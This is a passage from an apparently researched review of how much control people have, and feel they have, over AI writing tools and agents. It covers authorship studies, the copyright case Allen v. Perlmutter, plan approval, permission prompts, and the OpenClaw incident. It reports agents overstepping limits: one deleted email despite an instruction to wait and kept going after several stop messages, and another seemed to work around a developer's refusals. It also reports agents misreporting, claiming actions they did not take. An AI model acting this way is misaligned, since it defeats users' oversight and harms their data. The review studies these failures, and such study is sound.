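The participants who left out the AI may not have meant to deceive anyone, because a name on a postcard normally shows who sent it, and people sign greetings cards without claiming to have written the verse. Some regarded the AI as a tool, and 17 of the 30 thought that people should not have to label text written with AI. One worried that friends would be offended to learn that the sender had not bothered to write.

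The form itself probably caused many of the omissions. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave another 96 people finished postcards and asked them to pick the authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Seventy-one credited the AI and 26% left it out, compared with 77% of those who got finished postcards in the first experiment. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people seem much more willing to credit an AI when they can see that it is an acceptable answer.

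Each participant in the second experiment also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though it came from the same set of GPT-3 texts. Participants felt equally little control over both postcards, but they assigned themselves slightly more ownership when they believed an AI had written the text. Their contribution was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how they saw the ghostwriter. Several said a person had feelings or a right to credit that software lacked. In one of Caspar and colleagues' shock experiments, people similarly felt more responsible when a robot carried out their orders than when a person did.

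Seventy-nine people credited Sasha and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a test value of 31.92, but the same test cannot produce a value above 8 with these counts. The evidence that people credit human ghostwriters more readily is therefore weaker than it appears.

Participants' feeling that the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly with whether they credited it (a correlation of 0.24). So a person's name on a text is a poor guide to whether they feel like its author. Both experiments took place before journals such as *Nature* had published rules on crediting AI, and people may follow different conventions now.

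### What makes a text feel like one's own

People feel much more like authors when they write most of the text and the AI fills in phrases. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with an AI writing assistant. Participants pressed Tab whenever they wanted suggestions for what to write next. They could accept, change or ignore the suggestions, and type instructions such as "use positive language" in a separate box.

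Participants reported a strong sense of control and ownership. In interviews, they said they felt in control because the software made suggestions only when asked, and because they could reject or rewrite them. The suggestions were also short, so participants still had to do much of the writing. They felt the letter was theirs when it contained their own ideas and experiences, when they had done the work, or when it sounded like them. Some felt less ownership after accepting many suggestions.

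These are participants' own explanations, and the experiment did not test them by taking away the ability to edit or reject text. Some participants said that entering one instruction at a time kept them actively involved, but the experiment did not vary the number of instructions, so it does not show whether giving ten instead of two would make a letter feel more like theirs.

A small study of a creative tool suggests that giving people more say may raise their sense of agency without making them feel like authors. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) built a program that asks users questions and shows them its assumptions before it makes an image, story or video. If a user requests a picture of a cat hosting a party, a diagram might show that the picture will include a patio, and the user can change this before the picture is made.

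Eight people who worked at the researchers' institution used the program for 30 minutes, then rated its effect on a scale from 1 ("diminished") to 5 ("augmented"), with 3 meaning "no change". The average was 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, which meant willingness to take public credit.

Average ratings for ownership and authorship were low, but participants disagreed sharply. One felt like the author regardless of the tool. Another felt no ownership because a company's logo had appeared in an output, a reminder that the model had learned from other people's work. A third had answered so many multiple-choice questions that they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. That participant had made more decisions than someone who types a single prompt, but the options came from the software. With eight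 participants and no comparison group, these results can only suggest what to test next.

### Comparing people's estimates with the logs

None of this shows whether people judge their own contribution correctly. Wang and Pushkarna recorded only how participants felt, reasoning that a person's sense of agency does not reliably match how much they contributed. They took that view from earlier research and did not test it.

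Rismani and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test. Seven participants put their share of the letter at roughly 75–85%. According to the software's logs, participants typed an average of 61% of the characters in their letters in one group and 58% in the other. These averages cover all 48 participants, and the published results do not give the seven's own figures, so we can't tell whether the seven overestimated their share. Individuals varied enough that someone who had typed 80% of the characters would have been only about one standard deviation above average, so some of the seven may have been right even about the typing.

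At least one participant claimed 80–85% of the letter because it described their own experiences, but said that the assistant had formulated most of the words. That estimate could be accurate for the content but would be far too high for the wording. Character counts can understate a writer's part, because they leave out good choices among suggestions and ideas that the software then put into words. To find out whether people overestimate their part, researchers would need to ask separately about ideas and wording, and compare each person's answers with that person's own log.

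The experiment also suggests that people who feel ownership of a text have not necessarily checked it carefully. Rismani and colleagues had the software put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a nine-minute one that also explained how it worked. The two groups felt similar levels of ownership and control, but those who had seen the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made these participants trust it too much. However, this group included fewer native English speakers (42% compared with 67%), and the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer clearly significant after adjusting for this.

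### How much control copyright requires

The participant who claimed 80–85% of the letter as their own gave weight to the experiences it described and little to its wording. US copyright law instead protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves, and it requires the author to be human.

The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025 after more than 10,000 public comments, applies these principles to generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, the Office's position is that prompts alone do not make someone an author, because they give them too little control over how the AI carries them out. The Office compares prompting to a throw of the dice. A person can still gain protection by adding substantial creative elements,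 supplying their own work as input, or creatively selecting and arranging the material.

The Office can therefore protect some parts of a work and leave out others. According to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, after the Office learned that AI had made the pictures in a comic book, it replaced the book's registration with one that covered the story and layout but not the images. In 2025, the Office registered an AI-generated image because it found enough human authorship in the image.

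The rule on prompts has precedents in disputes between people. The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a 1989 case in which a woman told programmers what her company needed but took no part in writing the code. The court held that she was not an author of the program. In a 1991 case, a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author, because the printers had only transcribed his work.

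In effect, the test depends on how much an instruction leaves open. A person can be the author of something that others produce only if she makes the expressive choices and they carry them out.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

The clearest challenge to this position comes from Jason Allen, who used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* recounts that the picture won an award at the Colorado State Fair. Allen applied to register it in September 2022 as its sole author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked him how he had made the picture.

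Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. They covered the subject, composition, colours, tone and style, but he declined to disclose their wording. Midjourney produced a grid of four images for each prompt. He chose one image, had the software generate four variations on it, and accepted one. He then increased its resolution and corrected flaws and other details in Photoshop.

An examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work of his own and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to that work. Allen refused to disclaim the Midjourney image. The Office rejected his application and twice upheld that decision. He sued in September 2024, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

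The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI and doesn't penalise artists for using it. It objects to Allen's claim to the whole picture because the Midjourney image is still a substantial part of the final work. It argues that prompts don't work as direct instructions to Midjourney, and that the visual details depend mostly on the model's training data and the random noise from which each image starts. It takes the 600-odd attempts as a sign that Allen was searching for an image he liked, and says that neither his effort nor his choice among the results makes him the author.

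Allen's best argument is a comparison with photography. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he made it to the court in August 2025. A photographer decides what to aim for, and a machine produces an image full of details she did not place there. She may take hundreds of shots and keep one. The Supreme Court nevertheless accepted in 1884 that a photographer could be an author. Allen's lawyer told the Copyright Office that the image Allen accepted was similar to what he had intended. That gives Allen a serious claim if an author is someone who uses a machine to realise a picture she has in mind.

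The Office accepts that authors need not make a work with their own hands, but it argues that whoever or whatever carries out their instructions must not add any expression of its own. In its view, Midjourney did add expression, because it had to turn Allen's general ideas into particular shapes and colours. The Office also argues that Allen cannot become the author of the image by adopting it afterwards.

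The comparison with a camera is weakest on predictability. A photographer who steps to the left knows roughly how the picture will change, but a person who repeats a prompt may get a different image because the starting noise has changed. The comparison is stronger on selection, though choosing among finished images determines little of what is in them. Allen's 624 prompts produced at least 2,496 images, and picking one of them conveys about as much information as 11 yes-or-no decisions (log₂ 2,496 ≈ 11.3). This doesn't count what he put into the prompts. If he revised each prompt in response to the previous images, he may have had considerable influence over the broad design but hardly any over the details.

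Allen and the Office also mean different things by control, as in the steering experiments. Allen ended up with a picture close to what he wanted, while the Office asks whether the picture's particular features followed from what he typed. Making hundreds of attempts could well lead someone to feel that an image is theirs, since people tend to feel more ownership of things they have worked on, but the attempts don't count under the Office's test. Nobody has measured what Allen feels, and his legal claim can't substitute for measuring it.

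The case was still undecided on 25 November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that both sides had asked the judge to rule without a trial. Allen filed his request on 25 August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office filed its own on 16 January 2026.

The Supreme Court has not settled the question either. In March 2026, it declined to hear an appeal by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the author of a picture. According to Newsmax's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Dispute Over AI Material* (2026), Thaler said the system had worked independently, whereas artists who use Midjourney say they made their images with its help. Lower courts had rejected Thaler's copyright application because the picture had no human author, so it remains unclear how much a person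 must contribute to count as the author.

A ruling in Allen's case may also leave much of this unresolved. The judge is reviewing whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had. That evidence does not include the wording of Allen's prompts, so the court cannot compare what he asked for with what Midjourney produced, or test how much the picture would change if someone reused the same prompts.

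## Approving an AI agent's plans and commands

A person who types one request and waits for the result, as the woman did with her Lisbon booking, has no say in what the AI agent does in between. Many agents now let users step in at two points. Before starting, the agent can propose a plan and wait for the user to agree. While working, it can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. For the Lisbon trip, the plan might include choosing a hotel by the river, and a prompt might ask whether to pay €412 for it.

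Having to approve an agent's plans or commands increases the user's actual control if she would reject those she does not want and the agent would then do something else. It may also make her feel in control when she approves them without reading them.

### A plan that people could edit

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a "plan mode" they had built at Microsoft for an Excel agent. In this mode the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked questions, such as what period a household budget should cover, and then displayed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Users could rewrite, delete or reorder the steps themselves, or ask for changes in the chat. They could also run the plan up to a chosen step and look at the result before going on.

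The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly, but almost none had used an agent to work on them. Each did one task of about 15 minutes in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Some made a budget and a personal schedule, while others searched large tables for a film and a holiday.

Only two people edited the plan, and six ran part of it. Yet 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, which they saw as a way to control or steer the agent. In a questionnaire comparing the two versions, participants also tended to say they could steer the agent better in plan mode. However, the finished workbooks contained much the same kinds of information in both versions.

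| Measure | Plan mode | Immediate start |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements per person | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Requirements given in answer to the agent's questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements given after seeing changes to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Average time on the task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| People who felt creatively responsible for the result | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| People very satisfied with the result | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

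Kumar and colleagues conclude that such features are valuable even when people do not use them, because the features improve the experience of working with the agent. This benefit would be doubtful if the features gave people only a feeling of control.

### Whether an unused option is control

An option can give someone real control even if she never uses it. A taxi passenger who is happy with the route is right to think she can still tell the driver to turn. In the assisted steering tasks, the keys that would have turned the dot away from the square did nothing, but the participants did not know this. The spreadsheet users, like the passenger, could have removed a step they disliked, and most of them may have liked the plan.

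Participants had also helped to shape the plan by answering 88 of the agent's 99 questions, mostly before the plan existed. Ten of the 24 then changed the first plan they saw, at least eight of them by typing in the chat. Counting only the people who used the edit buttons therefore greatly understates how much participants steered the agent.

Plan mode may still have given people influence, even though the workbooks were similar. With the other version, they steered later, by asking for changes once they saw what the agent had made. Plan mode seems to have let people influence the work earlier, without clearly increasing their influence. The comparison might also have missed some differences, because for budgets and schedules the researchers counted types of content, such as whether a budget covered taxes. But participants also judged the workbooks similarly, with 19 of the 24 saying that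 the plan-mode workbook was what they had been aiming for and 20 saying so of the other.

There are stronger reasons to doubt how much control the plan gave participants. The agent chose which questions to ask, so participants who answered them and left the plan unchanged decided only what the agent had raised. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this made the results more alike. They had also told the agent to keep technical details out of the plan, so approving it left many smaller choices open. Being able to delete a bad step helps only if participants notice that it is bad. The experiment did not test whether they would, which it could have done by adding a step that contradicted their request.

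The praise for editing is weak evidence. Before the plan-mode task, the researcher showed participants how to edit the plan and run part of it, but gave a much shorter introduction to the other version. Participants then thought aloud in front of the same researcher. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal tutorials may have affected participants' impressions.

*SHRIMP* (2026), a study of robot planning, supports the idea that editing makes people feel more in control. Participants rated their control higher when they could step through and edit the robot's plan than when they saw no plan, though some of this increase may have come from seeing the plan rather than being able to edit it. They also found the task more demanding when they could edit the plan than when they could only view it.

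People do edit plans when the task encourages it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested AI agents as everyday assistants, and 104 of the 121 participants given a role in planning edited at least one plan. The low number in the Excel study doesn't necessarily mean that people generally ignore plans. It may instead reflect good plans, an easier alternative in the chat or the short time available.

### How often people say no

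Far more data exist on how people respond to permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The rejection rate is close to the share of spreadsheet users who changed their first plan (42%), although rejecting a plan is not quite the same as asking for a change.

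Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too, so an approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless.

Plans may have a higher rejection rate because they are wrong more often, rather than because people examine them better. But people are also better placed to judge a plan. It describes in ordinary language what they will get, and they know best whether they want it. When they answer a prompt, they often have to judge a technical command after dozens of others that day, while thinking about something else.

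Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a bad command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

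Most testers did not refuse the planted command, although the prompt let them. This is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers had a good reason to refuse. A spreadsheet user who leaves a plan unchanged may be content with it, but hardly anyone who understood the planted command would have wanted it to run.

The exact percentages may not apply to developers at work. Anthropic published them to argue that software should review most actions instead of the user, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which may have made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so the 13.6% figure does not measure how well they told dangerous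 commands from safe ones.

The decline over a session also calls for some caution. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Testers who had already gone through 50 prompts when they saw it may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue and habit are still the most likely explanation, since people also pay less attention to other computer warnings as they see more of them.

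The experiment shows that the testers exercised little control over the planted command. It does not show that they believed they had more, because nobody asked them how much control they had felt.

### What a prompt lets people control

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

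A user in this position can answer yes or no, and her answer affects what happens, but she can't tell how, so she can't use it to get what she wants. She is like a participant in a steering task who can press either key but can't see the dot.

Refusing a command may also achieve less than the user expects, because it blocks one way of reaching a goal, whereas rejecting a plan can rule out the whole approach. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests while debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt that it had found a way round the refusals. Looking for another method after a refusal can be reasonable, as when the agent can finish the job without opening a private file, but the developer could not tell whether the new method respected the limit.

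Besides answering approval prompts, users can keep control over an agent by restricting which folders it may open, watching it work and interrupting it, or checking the result and undoing mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 57% said that they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. A misunderstood or misdirected task was a more common reason for intervening (65%) than a risky or destructive command (34%).

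People may approve some prompts readily because they rely on watching the agent and pay less attention to the prompts. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often. The increase in interruptions was modest, according to The Decoder's summary of the same research. Watching also can't fully replace checking the prompts, since a command can delete a file before anyone has time to react.

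### What developers say about their own checking

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the tester experiment suggests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work in software and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 48% said they read the requests carefully. In answer to another question, however, a third said they skimmed requests, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

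Developers may overrate their vigilance, since 48% say they read carefully but only 13.6% stopped the planted command. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two figures come from different people doing different work. Some developers openly say they check little. One interviewee said that, after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and another spoke of crossing their fingers.

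Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including internet access and reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, which is not a significant difference. A developer who says she checks the agent's work thoroughly may therefore be right about the code but not about everything the agent did to produce it.

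Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than those who had not to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey does not show why, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review may be sensible. But the difference suggests that developers skip close review for reasons other than ignorance of the risks.

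People seem to want the chance to decide even though they often say yes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who could set standing rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Yet people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, so being asked did little to change the outcome.

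None of these surveys measured the sense of agency. The closest evidence comes from two statements in Wu and colleagues' questionnaire. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six per cent worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. These developers seem to suspect that they have too little control over work they may have to answer for, rather than to have an illusion of control.

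### Do interfaces create a false sense of agency?

A philosophical argument about smartphones suggests one possible link between easy approvals and a feeling of control. It starts from a psychological model in which seeing a familiar object prepares the movement for using it, and conscious attention then allows or stops that movement. When attention is elsewhere, the movement may happen anyway, as when someone who means to take off only his shoes takes off his socks too.

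On this argument, people can feel agency over such actions because the feeling depends on cues that do not show whether they were paying attention. One cue is that the result matches what they expected, as in the comparator model, and another is that the action was easy to choose. In an experiment by Wenke, Fleming and Haggard, people followed an arrow telling them to press a left or right button, and a colour then appeared. They felt more in control of the colour when an earlier arrow, shown too briefly for them to notice, had pointed the same way as the one they followed.

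Apple and Microsoft advise developers to make apps predictable and effortless to use. They have good reason to, since people dislike apps that are neither. But if these qualities also produce the sense of agency, a person who picks up her phone with no particular aim and scrolls for half an hour will feel in control while mostly reacting to the screen. By this argument, devices regularly create illusions of agency, which make it harder for people to notice when someone is manipulating them.

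Permission prompts fit the first half of this account well. They look much alike, the user answers each with one key press, and the agent then continues as expected. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester experiment is what we would expect if pressing "approve" had become a habit that people performed without paying attention.

The second half, that people feel in control while this happens, has much less support. The feeling is inferred from the cues, with no measurements from people using phones. Seghezzi and colleagues suspected that the sense of agency instead fades as an action becomes routine. If so, the fiftieth approval would feel less like a decision than the first.

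Someone who approves a command out of habit is right to feel that she approved it and that the agent was waiting for her answer. She is mistaken only if she also believes that she weighed the command before approving it. Unlike the aimless phone user, a programmer has a goal, which she may be pursuing attentively while treating the prompts as interruptions.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) gives some evidence that easy, useful software does not reliably make people feel in control. It surveyed 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used chatbots every day. On scales from 1 to 5, their satisfaction averaged 4.22, but their perceived control averaged 3.33. For control, 45% chose one of the top two answers, compared with about 80% for each satisfaction question.

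The two ratings were only moderately related (a correlation of 0.32). In several of the steering tasks, good results raised people's ratings of control. Good results apparently have less of this effect on chatbot users, perhaps because they can see that the chatbot wrote the answer. People who felt comfortable correcting the chatbot reported somewhat more control (a correlation of 0.30), but those who double-checked its answers did not (0.06). This fits the idea that being able to change something gives people a sense of control that checking does not.

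The gap does not show whether people had more or less control than they felt. The scores for satisfaction (4.22) and perceived control (3.33) are not directly comparable, and Pyae did not measure how much users influenced the answers. The survey measured perceived control with a single question, and about 70% of the respondents were students. It also recorded general judgements, which could be realistic even if people have a false feeling of agency at the moment they click.

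Giving people something to adjust also does not always make them think better of a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people give feedback to a program that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some corrected the position of the boxes, while others only said whether the program was right. The researchers led some participants to believe that the program was learning from them, although it never changed. This belief had no significant effect on trust, and those who corrected the boxes trusted the program less than those who did not. Trust is different from the sense of agency, so the result is only indirect evidence against the argument, but it shows that a control with no effect does not automatically reassure people.

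Two thirds of Pyae's respondents also said they preferred to confirm a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. This preference was only weakly related to how much control they felt (a correlation of 0.19). Because these respondents were stating a preference and the Claude Code data record what other people did, the two sources together cannot show that anyone's confidence in approving was misplaced.

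A version of the tester experiment could show this if researchers asked each tester, at the end of the session, how much control she had felt over the agent and how many of the commands she had read properly. A tester who approved the planted command but said she had read them all would have misjudged her own part, while one who said she had stopped reading after the first twenty would have exercised just as little control but known it.

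## Instructions that an AI agent did not follow

Permission prompts only help if the agent stops to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), told an AI agent to wait for her approval before deleting any of her email. It began deleting anyway, and her messages telling it to stop had no effect. Her post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

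### From the test inbox to the real one

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands, read files and send messages. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. She had tested it for weeks on a small inbox she called her "toy inbox", and it had worked well.

She then gave the agent access to her real inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she told it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts.

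An agent like this works from a limited amount of text, its context window, which holds the user's messages, the agent's earlier steps and whatever it has read. Yue's real inbox was so large that it filled the window. The software then condensed the older text to make room, a step called compaction. Yue says the agent lost her instruction to wait during this step. If the condensed version kept the clean-up task but left out that condition, it would have read like an order to go ahead.

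Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm and had told it to stop three times by 6:03, the last time in capitals. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down by hand.

Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted, and the posts that Willison reproduced give no number. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that it deleted Summer Yue's entire inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the number at over 200, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, mentions hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Summer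 Yue* records only an attempt to delete emails. "Entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration, since the agent's command spared recent emails and those on the list.

The explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which she said that, before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She added that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out.

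### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue's instruction was a request, so it worked only if the AI model retained and followed it. A limit that holds even when the model fails to do so has to sit outside the model, in software that checks each command before it runs. Similarly, someone who lends her flat to a friend can ask him not to drive her car, but taking the keys with her stops him from driving it even if he forgets.

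OpenClaw's documentation makes the same distinction. The May 2026 version calls safeguards written into the model's standing instructions "soft guidance only" and says hard enforcement comes from approval settings, tool restrictions and similar measures.

| Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the chat | The model still has the instruction and follows it |
| Rule in the agent's memory file | The model follows the rule, which survives compaction |
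| Built-in "stop" command | The user types a phrase that the software recognises |
| Approval required for every command | The user notices and refuses a bad command |
| Only listed commands allowed | The list leaves out harmful commands |
| All commands blocked | Nobody changes the setting |

According to its documentation, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user. Yue's agent evidently worked this way, since it kept running commands while she was telling it to stop. If she had required approval for every command, the first deletion would have waited for her answer.

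Requiring approval also has weaknesses, because people approve many prompts out of habit and a single approved command can delete hundreds of emails. Preventing the agent from deleting anything would have been safer, and hardly less useful to Yue, because she had only asked for suggestions.

Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but OpenClaw did not stop. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her it has a built-in response to a message consisting only of the word "stop". The software probably didn't recognise her messages as stop commands and passed them to the model as ordinary text. Version 2026.2.24, released within days of her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, according to OpenClaw's release notes.

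So Yue could probably have stopped the agent from her phone, but this option gave her little control because she did not know which words would work.

When Yue asked the agent what had happened, it produced an apology and said it had saved a permanent rule requiring it to show her its plan and get her approval before acting. Saving the rule protects it from compaction but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

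### How much control Yue thought she had

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she "got overconfident" after weeks of good results on the test inbox. It seems from her account that she expected the agent to follow her instruction and thought the final decision was still hers. But nobody measured how much control she felt, and she described her confidence only after it had proved misplaced. Confidence in an agent's reliability is also not quite the same as a sense of agency over its actions.

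If she felt in control while using the test inbox, that was reasonable, because her instructions had worked there. The feeling became an illusion of control when she moved to the real inbox, where she could no longer rely on the instruction and didn't know it. She could not have learned this from several weeks of success with the test inbox, which was too small to put the instruction at risk.

The agent's commands appeared on her phone as it ran them, so within minutes she knew it was not waiting for her. If it had not shown them, she might have kept believing she was in control until she next opened her inbox.

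### What other users report

Similar complaints are common enough to classify. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. A language model sorted the posts, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

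They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and divided them into 23 categories. These are some of the categories closest to Yue's case, along with the most common one.

| Type of failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it did not take | 10.3% |
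| Acting outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |

The posts show that ignored instructions are one of users' main complaints about agents, but these percentages do not measure how often agents fail. People post about experiences that annoy them, most of the posts came from communities interested in programming or in running their own models, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. Complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the period, perhaps because models got better at following them.

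In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents often. Each person read descriptions of five types of failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious and how easy to notice they were. The types rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Taking a consequential step without asking was among the types rated both serious and hard to notice.

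Unnoticed failures matter for the sense of control because people can't learn from a failure they never see. They also limit the survey, since a participant whose agent had gone beyond its instructions without her noticing would have answered that this had never happened to her.

### Regretting a task that went well

Yue's agent did something she had forbidden, but people can also be unhappy when an agent does what they asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, using made-up documents and a test email account. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5.

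| Task | The task succeeded | Trust in the agent | The agent should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. In their written comments, all 20 objected to this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret over something an agent did well but that the person would not have authorised. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

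The email is an odd example of an unauthorised action, because the agent's task was to write and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but thought it should have waited for someone to review the text first. The students had authorised an email but not its wording. The same could be said of the riverside hotel in the Lisbon booking.

The evidence that the students' regret was unrelated to quality is also weaker than the name suggests. The email got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have wanted a preview because they would have changed something. The researchers identified regret from written comments and did not ask students to rate it. They also did not ask how much control the students felt.

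Pochampally and colleagues think students wanted to be asked because the email reached another person and could not be taken back. High stakes alone did not have this effect in the assignment check, but there the agent only gave advice and did not submit anything, so there was little to approve. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways. Every student also did them in the same order.

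People other than students also want the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. In their own words, participants often said they would let an agent do much of the work but wanted to stay involved or make the final decision themselves. An enforced approval step would have given the students the final say and would also have protected Yue, although her agent broke an instruction and theirs followed one.

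### What people change after a failure

A failure like Yue's ought to correct an inflated sense of control, but neither the survey by Mittal and colleagues nor the student experiment measured people's sense of control before and after such a failure. They offer indirect evidence about whether people are willing to delegate again.

Of the 20 students, 18 considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. The students stated these intentions at the end of a 45-minute session in which nothing of their own was at risk.

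In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a type of failure were 0.87 points more willing, on the five-point scale, to delegate after it than people who had only read about it and thought it plausible. They also considered it less serious and easier to notice. Experience may have taught them that such failures are manageable. But the researchers recruited people who were still using agents, so anyone who had given up on them after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. People who had experienced a failure may also have been thinking of a mild one.

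By contrast, Wheeler and colleagues cite older experiments in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than humans. Those algorithms gave advice, and people may be more forgiving of an agent because it saves them work.

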